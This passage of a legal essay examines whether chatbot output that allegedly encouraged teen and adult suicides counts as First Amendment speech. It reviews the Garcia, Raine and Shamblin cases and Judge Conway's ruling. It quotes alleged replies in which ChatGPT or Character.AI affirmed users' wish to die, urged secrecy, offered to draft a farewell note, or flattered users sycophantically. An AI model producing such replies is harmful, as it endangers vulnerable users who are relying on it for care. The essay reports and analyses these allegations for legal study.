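# Is Encouragement of Suicide by an AI System Protected Speech or Conduct?

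## What the chatbots are said to have written, and the free-speech rules that apply

A chatbot is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones run on large language models, which companies train on very large collections of text. Since October 2024, US families whose relatives died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot have sued two of these companies, OpenAI and Character Technologies. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant, while Character Technologies' Character.AI app offers companion chatbots, which play a character and maintain a social or emotional relationship with the user. The families allege that the chatbot's output, meaning the text it produces in reply to a user, encouraged or assisted the death. The companies deny responsibility, and some of their defenses invoke the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government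 from abridging the freedom of speech.

### Three deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent his last months talking with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that the conversations were sexualised and that he became increasingly isolated from reality. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) reports, citing screenshots, that the chatbot's final messages declared love for him and urged him to "come home to me as soon as possible". According to legal filings, he died moments later. The phrase doesn't mention death and would seem romantic if read alone, so its meaning depends on their earlier conversations. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a more direct allegation, that the chatbot asked whether "he had a plan" for suicide.

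Character Technologies responded by citing its guardrails, measures that stop, change or interrupt harmful output. These included suicide-prevention resources the company announced on the day Garcia sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed without deciding whether the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had evaluated Garcia's account.

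Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died on 11 April 2025. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) describes his exchanges with ChatGPT at length. He started in September 2024 with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and about feeling nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. The early replies quoted in the complaint are mild. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked him open questions about what still mattered to him.

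The later ones are not. When Adam wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the reply suggested that his brother did not really know him, and ended "Still listening. Still your friend." When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plan and stop him, the reply urged him to keep it out of sight. Five days before his death, he worried that his parents would blame themselves. ChatGPT wrote "You don't owe anyone that" about his duty to survive for their sake, then offered to draft a farewell note. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT supplied practical information about methods over several months, through the final conversation.

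In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used the product. It also argued that his misuse of the platform led to the harm (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

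The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Raines allege that Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April, so 100 referrals could leave most of the exchanges without one. A single reply can also give a crisis number and then do what the user asked. The count does not show when the referrals came or what followed them. But the Raines' lawyers chose which passages to quote from thousands of chats. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts also bear on causation, which his parents have to prove however bad the output was.

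The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, sued OpenAI in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused his mental illness and suicide, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm McGuireWoods. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, quotes what appears to be ChatGPT's last message to him, which included the words "rest easy" and "you did good". Those words offer no practical help, so any effect they had came from the approval they expressed.

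Nobody disputes that the three died, and OpenAI itself relies on Adam Raine's chat history. The parties dispute what the complete logs show and whether the output caused the deaths. A complaint is one side's account. When a defendant asks for early dismissal, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A ruling at that stage, such as the one in Garcia's case, does not establish what happened.

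### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The Shamblins' suit was one of seven that two plaintiffs' organisations filed against OpenAI in California on the same day. Four of the seven users died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The other three survived what Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) calls delusional disorders, with consequences ranging from involuntary commitment to debt.

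Several of these civil suits draw on criminal law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports the plaintiffs' own tally of the first eight cases (the seven plus Raine): five allege wrongful death, and four use California's criminal statute on aiding suicide to establish negligence. Only the Shamblins also use the manslaughter statute.

In February 2026 a judge joined twelve cases, including Raine and Shamblin, into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431), *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused the cases until a trial judge took over and barred both sides from pursuing challenges to the pleadings in the meantime, which helps explain why the legal questions have moved slowly.

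Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases. At a hearing in July, when about two dozen suits were pending, plaintiffs' lawyers told him to expect 50 or more. The litigation also names Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the dispute could last for years. In August Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), published on 1 December by the local news site The San Francisco Focal, gives the latest count, 33 suits.

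Most of the 33 allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. OpenAI argues that this doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service. Whether it does was still undecided at the start of December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

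One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT turned a conversation about Stoic philosophy towards death, and that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, expects the suit to join the coordinated group, and the December count includes it in the 33.

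Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as unfounded claims of safety. That charge concerns what OpenAI told parents and customers about ChatGPT, and misleading advertising has much weaker constitutional protection than most other speech. The families' suits, by contrast, repeatedly focus on what ChatGPT wrote.

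### How a model produces a reply

A language model generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than retrieving a stored answer. When a user sends a message, the company's software combines the company's instructions, the conversation so far and, on some services, notes saved from earlier conversations into one input. The model converts this input into numbers and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness that favours the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the input and runs the calculation again. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the reply.

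A chatbot's model puts nearly all the probability for the next word on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over many possible openings after a message about grief. No employee writes the reply or reads it before the user does, and the same message sent twice can produce two different replies. Each calculation also takes in the earlier conversation, so a long and intimate exchange makes later replies more likely to have the same tone.

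The company controls the chatbot's replies mostly indirectly, and its deepest influence comes through training. The model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of collected text. The company then rewards replies that human raters or other models score highly. This largely determines how warm the chatbot is, what it refuses, and how readily it agrees. Raters tend to like replies that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and affirm the user.

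A system prompt, the text that the company places before every conversation, is quicker to change. It can include, for example, an instruction to give a crisis number whenever a user mentions self-harm. It makes some replies more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them.

Filters come closest to controlling a particular reply. They are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's draft. They can block the draft, end the conversation or substitute a referral to a service such as 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline. A stricter filter stops more harmful output but also cuts off more students, novelists and people who only want to talk about a bad night.

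The Raines base much of their case on choices of this kind. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI at first had ChatGPT refuse outright to discuss self-harm, but replaced this rule in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The new instruction was to give users "a space" in which "to feel heard and understood", not to quit the conversation, and not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, they allege, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked instead for "extra care in risky situations". Adam's messages containing self-harm language then rose tenfold.

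The sequence suggests a causal link, but a boy whose condition was getting worse would probably have written more such messages under any rule. A written policy affects users only through training, prompts or filters, so the Raines will have to show how these changes affected Adam's conversations.

OpenAI treats its replies as something it can adjust. Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* that on the day the Raines sued, the company published a post on planned safeguards, including better blocking of content and easier access to emergency services. In the post, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

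### Coverage, protection and strict scrutiny

The First Amendment restrains government, including legislatures that write rules for chatbots and courts that order companies to pay damages. It does not stop a company from training its own chatbot to refuse a subject, and it gives users no claim against a company that does so.

Constitutional lawyers distinguish between coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to something at all, and protection, which is whether it shields something it covers from a given law or lawsuit. Two firms that agree to fix prices use words, but judges apply competition law to the agreement without any free-speech test, so it lies outside coverage. A newspaper article is covered, but the publisher may still have to pay damages if the article contains a deliberate lie that ruins someone's reputation. A company that defends its chatbot's output under the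 First Amendment needs to win on both questions.

For speech the First Amendment covers, the test a law must pass depends largely on whether the law targets content. A ban on loudspeakers after ten at night applies regardless of what the speaker says, so it would face an easier test than a ban on loudspeaker talks about suicide. The second ban singles out a subject, and under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) it would face strict scrutiny, as most laws that target content do. The government would have to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means.

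Strict scrutiny is hard to survive, even for laws meant to protect children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. California cited studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court found they showed correlation at best. It also faulted the law for restricting games but not other violent media. Few judges would doubt that preventing suicide is a compelling interest. The harder questions are whether the evidence shows that a chatbot's words cause suicide and whether a narrower rule would be enough.

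The government may punish some categories of speech for their content without passing that test. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court listed obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. Other decisions add true threats, fighting words and child sexual abuse material. The categories that matter most for chatbots are incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. Incitement is advocacy intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Speech integral to criminal conduct means words that are part of committing a separate crime, such as the instructions one robber gives another.

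Encouragement of suicide is not on the list, and a court cannot add it simply because the harm is grave. In *Stevens*, the government asked the Court to recognize depictions of animal cruelty as a new category, arguing that their harm to society outweighed their value. The Court refused to create exceptions by weighing harm against value and looked instead for a historical tradition of regulation.

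### Why a damages award counts as government action

The First Amendment is at issue in the families' suits against the companies, even though both sides are private parties, because of *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

In 1960 the *Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of the civil rights movement that contained errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel although the advertisement did not name him, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Alabama courts held that the Constitution limits only what states do, so it did not apply to a lawsuit between private parties. The Supreme Court disagreed because Alabama's courts had applied state law, and it did not matter that they had done so in a civil suit instead of a prosecution. The award was a thousand times the maximum fine under the state's criminal libel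 statute, and fear of such awards could silence a newspaper at least as effectively as fear of the fine.

Character Technologies made this argument against Garcia. In its brief, excerpted in slides from George Mason University (2026), the company compared her suit with failed suits over music, films and video games, and objected to "attempted regulation via tort law". OpenAI faces a dispute over the same defence in a suit about a shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man killed there alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

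*Sullivan* lets a defendant raise a First Amendment defense, but that defense can still fail. The Court allowed officials to win libel suits if they proved that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), it let a source recover damages from newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name out of print. The award was state action there too, but the law on broken promises applied to everyone, not just the press.

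### Six kinds of output

The phrase "encouraging suicide" covers several different things that the families complain of, so it is too loose to test against these rules. The table separates six. Its illustrations describe invented replies, and the last column gives an alleged example from the cases above where there is one.

| Kind of output | Illustration | Alleged example |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of suicide | A reply explains why suicide rates differ between countries. | Raine: a remark on how anxious people think about suicide |
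| Approval of it in the abstract | A reply argues that the law should allow assisted dying. | Habib: admiring accounts of how ancient philosophers died |
| Encouragement of one person | A reply tells a user that his own wish to die is sound. | Raine: the reply about what he owed his parents |
| Pressure at the moment of the act | A user writes that he is hesitating, and the reply urges him on. | Setzer: "come home to me" |
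| Practical help | A reply drafts a farewell letter on request. | Raine: the offer to draft a note |
| Failure to interrupt or refer | A user mentions a plan to die, and the reply returns to his homework. | Habib: no end to the conversation and no alert |

These kinds of output can be hard to tell apart. In the first example from Raine, Adam wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". That sentence would be general discussion in a psychology textbook, but it is at least arguably encouragement when sent to a 16-year-old who has just described the feeling as his own. The last kind differs from the others because the complaint is about something missing from the output, and a court that orders a company to supply a warning or a referral is requiring speech rather than punishing it.

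## Whether a model's output counts as speech

A company can raise the First Amendment as a defense to a family's suit only if the amendment covers the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando was the first US judge to face that question in a suicide case, Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, and in May 2025 she declined to answer it. Lawyers have argued about her order since, and some accounts of it are wrong.

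### What Conway decided

Character Technologies had asked her to dismiss the whole suit. Its chatbots were new, the company wrote, but "the principles requiring dismissal are long settled", a line that Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes. It meant the failed suits over songs, films and games to which it compared Garcia's. Some of those, according to a passage of the motion in AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, concerned speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide. (AEI is the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.)

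The company relied mainly on its users' rights. It argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbots write, and that a win for Garcia would violate the rights of millions of them. Garcia replied that the company could not assert other people's rights, and that in any case the output was not speech.

Conway rejected the objection that Character Technologies could not assert its users' rights. People in court can normally assert only their own rights, but judges make exceptions and have readily let sellers assert those of their customers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men who could not buy beer that women of the same age could. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), it let a lecturer who had given a contraceptive to an unmarried student rely on the rights of unmarried people. Conway treated Character Technologies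 the same way because Garcia wanted to restrict what it supplied to its users. In a footnote, she ruled out any right belonging to the chatbot itself because it is not a person, citing *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a case about a cat whose owners exhibited it as able to talk.

Winning this point only allowed the company to make its argument. In the *Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Conway called the users' right "purported" and put the word "speech" in quotation marks. The company still had to show that the output was speech, and it failed to do so.

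The company had compared its characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people talking on social media. Conway replied that a resemblance was not enough, and she treated the question as whether the output was expressive. The company had to explain how its chatbots resembled those media in the respects that had led courts to extend First Amendment coverage to them, and it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

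She found the most help in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court said that compiling and curating other people's posts can itself be expression. Barrett agreed but wondered how far that reasoning extended. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. Barrett thought the answer might differ for an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked whether a human being has chosen to exclude a particular view when the owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool, telling it to remove "hateful" posts and leaving a language model to determine which posts those are.

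Conway thought Character.AI's output more closely resembled the product of that last arrangement. Barrett's opinion gives little support for a ruling on that basis, because she raised questions without answering them, no other justice joined her, and she was discussing the removal of posts that people had written, not the writing of new text. But Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage", and she cited a ruling in which another Florida judge had declined to dismiss a case "in its infancy" while the law was unsettled. Leaving the question open was enough to defeat the free-speech defence for the time being, because the company was asking for dismissal.

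Courthouse News nonetheless reported that Conway had said large language models "are not speech", and then quoted the sentence in which she declined to decide. The Free Speech Center's account was better and included the words "at this stage", but it erred in the other direction. It reported that she had found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech, when she had found only that the company could argue for such a right. Conway also did not hold that the output was unprotected, because she never reached the question of protection. She did write that the company had to show the output was "protected speech", which conflates coverage and protection and may have misled some readers.

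In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the court had "so far" rejected the company's arguments, which was more careful than some of the press coverage. She also asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for "child exploitation through AI products". Congress can't settle that by statute, since the amendment binds Congress too.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, wanted an appeals court to take up the question at once. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so in June 2025 FIRE submitted its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which describes AI as "an integral and pervasive tool for communication". Conway's analysis of the speech question takes up about five of her 49 pages, and FIRE's page about the case,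 *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls it "cursory".

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled, and it dismissed and closed the case before anyone had added to Conway's five pages on the speech question. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026) shows that by June the court was dealing with a law firm's claim to a share of the fees. Because Conway is a federal trial judge, her order doesn't bind other judges, including the state judge in San Francisco who has the coordinated cases against OpenAI. Either side there can cite it only as persuasive reasoning.

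### The argument that nobody is speaking

The argument that a model's output is not speech has two premises: that speech needs a person who means something by it, and that no person means the words a model generates. If both are true, even fluent output is not speech.

*Spence v. Washington* (1974) supports the claim about meaning. After the US invasion of Cambodia and the killing of students at Kent State University, a college student taped a peace symbol to an American flag and hung it upside down from his window. The state convicted him of misusing the flag. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because he had intended to convey a particular message and people who saw the flag were likely to understand it. Judges have since used those two conditions to test for expressive conduct, meaning acts that communicate without words. If the wind turned a man's flag upside down, it would fail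 the test because he intended no message, even if every passer-by thought he was protesting.

A model's reply looks like the slipped flag, in that readers find a message in it that nobody put there. But *Spence* is a test for acts, and a chatbot produces words. Conway accepted this objection from the company and then tried to answer it. She reasoned that judges use the test to see whether an act is enough like speech, so speech must already have the quality the test looks for, which she called being expressive.

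Conway's step holds only if "expressive" is used loosely. Speech normally expresses something, but that doesn't mean somebody must have intended the particular message. Conway herself cited a decision that speech has a message even when the message is unclear or open to interpretation. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a case about a parade, the Supreme Court said that a speaker doesn't need a narrow, definite message, since otherwise the First Amendment would not protect the paintings of Jackson Pollock or the nonsense verse of Lewis Carroll. Opponents of coverage can still answer that Carroll and Pollock were people who each meant to make something.

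*Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) describes a stricter condition than *Spence*, "speech certainty", proposed by a group of Stanford law graduates. Under this condition, words are speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. The graduates argue that it rules out any system that relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. The condition does exclude chatbots. As Navaroli notes, it also excludes spam filters, and it is hard to reconcile with *Moody*, where the Court treated the curation of enormous numbers of posts as expression although software does most of the sorting.

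*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, gives the fullest defence of the claim that no person means the words a model produces. Salib argues that the output can't be the model's own protected speech because the model has no constitutional rights. He also argues that it isn't the developer's speech, because the developer has built a system that can produce nearly any statement, including countless ideas that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. He compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's expression. Video games are different, in his view, because their makers design them to convey something in particular. Finally, he argues that the output isn't the user's speech, because asking a question doesn't make someone the author of the answer, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

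Computer scientists have made a similar point. Navaroli cites a well-known 2021 article in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project brought Garcia's suit, distinguishes words from speech and says that only speech deserves First Amendment protection.

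The developer is the weak point in Salib's list. Companies train a model to be warm or blunt and write rules on what it may discuss, so human choices do much to shape a reply even if nobody chose the sentence. Whether that makes the company the speaker is a separate dispute. Salib's conclusion is milder than his title. He thinks the law has lesser protections for things that are nobody's speech but help people speak or listen, and that these can apply to AI output. Courts would then review a safety rule under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny.

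### The argument from new media and from listeners

Supporters of coverage start with the Supreme Court's treatment of earlier media. In *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the Court treated cinema as a business outside the freedom of speech and let Ohio keep its film censors. It abandoned that view in *Joseph Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952). In *Brown*, California argued that video games were different because the player takes part in the violence. The Court rejected that argument and held that games are covered because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as older media do, and through the player's interaction with the virtual world. FIRE argues that Conway's order breaks with this tradition.

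The history of First Amendment coverage for films and video games shows that novelty and interactivity are poor reasons for refusing coverage. It is less useful for answering Salib's argument, because people write films and games, including the dialogue the Court had in mind in *Brown*, while no person wrote the replies that Sewell Setzer read.

Supporters also deny that words have to meet the *Spence* test. When a legislature bans a pamphlet, no judge first asks the author to prove that he had a particular message and that readers would understand it. Courts have never required a particular message from pure speech, according to one of the opinions Conway quoted, a concurrence in a case about school uniforms. If that is right, a reply in English sentences is speech on its face, and the intentions behind it matter only later, when a court asks whether an exception applies.

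The best argument for treating a model's output as speech is that listeners have a right to receive it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the burden to American addressees, so it did not need to recognize any rights of the foreign publishers. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers successfully challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. They had nothing to advertise, but they had an interest in knowing the prices.

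In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson agree that a program has no rights, but they think the developer's rights may sometimes be enough to protect its output. They put more weight on the rights of users, who have a right to listen and also a right to speak when they use a chatbot to write something of their own. On this view, a court does not have to decide what the machine means, because the law is keeping the user from a reply he wanted to read.

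Corbin Barthold takes the same side in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026). He wrote the essay at TechFreedom, a think tank, and by September he was a litigation fellow at NetChoice, the internet trade association that was a party in *Moody*. On a panel that month, he called a language model a tool of speech, like a video camera, and said people should think of an attempt to censor it as an attack on themselves (transcript in Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026). He also said that an American has a right to read Aristotle even if Aristotle has no First Amendment rights.

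Aristotle and the publishers in *Lamont* meant what they wrote, though. Those examples prove that a listener's right can exist when the speaker has no rights, but not that it can exist when there is no speaker. In *Virginia Pharmacy*, the Court wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", which makes the second claim harder to defend. The Court had no reason in 1976 to think about text without an author, so the sentence doesn't settle the matter, but a judge who wanted to refuse First Amendment coverage would certainly quote it.

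AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says Conway's ruling "misses the mark" and calls it unfortunate that chatbot output might not count as speech. Her reasoning does have a gap, because she let the company assert its users' rights but then asked only whether a human had made an expressive choice in producing the output. That question is about speakers, so it was the wrong test if listeners' rights don't depend on a speaker's rights.

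### Four hard examples

A program that prints random letters will occasionally produce an English sentence. On Salib's argument, that sentence is nobody's speech, which seems right. But if a state made it a crime to run the program without a filter that deletes any sentence criticising the governor, most First Amendment lawyers would object even though the sentences have no author, because the state would be choosing which ideas people may read. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who was on the September panel with Barthold and is much more willing than he is to regulate, called this kind of control probably the largest First Amendment danger in the field. A limit on the program's electricity use would not raise the same concern. So a law's target matters as well as the source of the words, and a rule that the First Amendment never covers such output would give a judge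 no way to distinguish the two laws.

Navigation apps are a problem for theories that define speech by the speaker's intention. Suppose an app tells a driver to turn left onto a bridge that has collapsed. Engineers wrote the phrase "turn left" and meant drivers to act on it, so there is more human intention behind those words than behind a chatbot's reply. Yet hardly anyone would call them speech in the constitutional sense, since the driver uses them much as he uses the steering wheel. An intention test would therefore wrongly treat the app's instruction as the stronger candidate for speech. A theory based on listeners has a problem too, because the driver wants the information. Its supporters have to say either that some words only serve to operate something, or that the First Amendment covers the instruction and still lets the driver sue. A chatbot's practical help with a suicide somewhat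 resembles the navigation instruction, but a reply telling a user that his wish to die is sound resembles it much less.

If a model has memorised *Moby-Dick* and reproduces a chapter on request, both sides can agree that the output is covered as speech, because Herman Melville meant the words even though a machine copied them. Suppose the user then asks for a summary, and after that for a new chapter in Melville's style. At some point the text no longer has a human author. This is difficult for opponents of coverage, because it is hard to say at which request that happens, and the reader's interest in the text hardly changes. Their best reply is probably that the law often draws a line across a gradual change, and that the reader of the new chapter still has whatever lesser protection Salib would allow.

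The companion persona is the example closest to Garcia's case, and it gives the strongest support to both sides. A chatbot playing a queen from *Game of Thrones* offers characters, dialogue and plot, features the Supreme Court listed in *Brown*. Nobody doubts that Sewell's own messages were speech. Users can create such characters by supplying a name and a description, and they write their own side of every scene, so a rule on the chatbot's replies also affects what they can write.

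But Garcia alleged that the characters stuttered, showed the moving dots of someone typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Unlike a reader of fiction, who knows that an author made it up, a boy who believes that someone loves him wants something other than ideas. The company that supplies it is close to running the kind of algorithm Barrett described, which presents whatever the user will like. *Brown* therefore fits the persona well only if the user knows he is playing a game.

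### Whether every talking product would qualify

Critics of the listener's right worry that it has no clear limit. If a customer's wish to hear the words is enough, the maker of any talking product, even a lift that announces floors or a bathroom scale that reads out a weight, could invoke the First Amendment against a safety rule. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove other people's posts, which the users claimed a right to hear. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Barrett, called the theory "startlingly broad" and required a concrete connection between the listener and a particular speaker. A chatbot's user plainly has a connection to the replies he receives, but whether he has one to a speaker depends on the original question of whether those replies are anyone's speech.

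According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, not all courts are enthusiastic about a right to receive speech, and it is unclear what First Amendment role the companies have if they are neither the listeners nor the publishers. In Garcia's case, the listener was also the person harmed. This matters less than it may seem, because the company was asserting the rights of all its users, including those the suit does not mention, and a court-ordered change to the chatbot would affect them too. In older cases, too, the speech could hurt some listeners. Virginia defended its ban on drug-price advertising partly as a way to protect customers, and the Court replied that the state should let people have the information and judge it for themselves, though that reasoning is much less persuasive when the listener is a suicidal 14-year-old.

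Supporters of coverage respond to the worry about lifts and scales by arguing that such products could still be regulated. A rule that a scale must not give its owner an electric shock has nothing to do with words, so the First Amendment would not bar it even if every sentence from the scale were speech. A rule that the scale must be accurate does concern words, but the law has long punished false statements about goods. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another member of the September panel, thinks users clearly have free-speech interests in chatbots, but she added that the First Amendment "has never been absolute". She sees the hard question as which harmful replies should lead to liability, and for whom.

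This deals with the scale better than with the chatbot. Garcia complained partly about what the characters wrote to her son, and damages for that would depend on the content of the words. If the First Amendment doesn't cover the reply, a court could treat it like any other hazard, but if it does, the family needs a reason why the amendment fails to protect this speech. Iorio instead proposes that courts consider the particular feature, because some of what developers do in building a chatbot is expressive and a lot of it is not. Conway did something like this elsewhere in her order, when she let Garcia's product claims proceed to the extent they concerned the app's design. This approach is slower than a single answer for all output, but it probably fits the cases better.

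### What other courts have done

Two days before Conway's order, a state judge in Georgia ruled in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group, and Walters sued for libel and lost. The judge found that a reader who had seen the company's warnings, as the journalist had, would not take the output as a statement of fact, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor damage. She also held him to the rule from *Sullivan* that a public figure must prove knowing or reckless falsehood. That rule exists only because of the First Amendment, so she assumed that the amendment applied to ChatGPT's output. She did not explain why, and the outcome did not depend on it, since Walters would have lost on the other grounds. A later court that has to decide the question can treat her assumption as a sign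 of how natural First Amendment coverage seems in a libel case, but hardly as authority.

In July 2026 Navaroli wrote that US courts had still given no definitive guidance. The nearest rulings since then concern Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, which Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging as a restriction on speech. The trial judge refused to suspend the ban because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues. Judges usually grant such a request only if they see some merit in the claim, so the hold is encouraging for xAI. But it is not a ruling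 that the images are speech, and a person who orders a picture of a named individual contributes much more to its content than Adam Raine did to ChatGPT's replies.

A federal court in San Jose came closer to Barrett's question in August, in a case against several large technology companies. According to Techdirt's critical account, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the court treated a platform's decision to block speech as protected and its recommendation of speech as unprotected. If other judges accept that distinction, it will help plaintiffs who say that a chatbot merely gives each user more of what that user responds to, although the ruling concerned posts that people wrote, not a model's output.

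Law360 reports a dispute over the same defence in the suit over the Florida State University shooting, and that case may produce a more direct answer. But the output allegedly helped a man plan an attack on others, so the court might base its ruling on the crime without deciding the question Conway left open.

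## Whose words they are, and whose intent counts

A judge who ruled that a chatbot's reply is speech would still have to decide whether the speaker is the company, the user, the model or no one. The answer affects the company's rights, since a speaker has a stronger First Amendment claim than a business that only supplies words to listeners. It also affects blame, because several of the families' claims depend on what someone knew or intended.

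### The company

The company trained the model, wrote the system prompt and sells the result under its own name. Its best authority is Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion in *Moody*, which is more favorable to the company than the Barrett concurrence that Conway used.

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Justice Kagan built on U.S. Supreme Court cases about older media. In one of them, *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because choosing what to print is an editor's own expression. *Moody* applies the same principle when a state orders a platform to carry posts it would rather leave out. Kagan wrote that Facebook makes an "expressive product" reflecting "its own views and priorities" (quoted in the magazine *Reason*) when it removes or demotes posts under its written standards. This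 is true even though Facebook lets most posts through.

A system prompt is much like those written standards. Employees write it in ordinary language, they can explain its purpose, and it excludes some content. If a state ordered OpenAI to delete an instruction that ChatGPT must never praise suicide, the company could make almost the same argument as Facebook.

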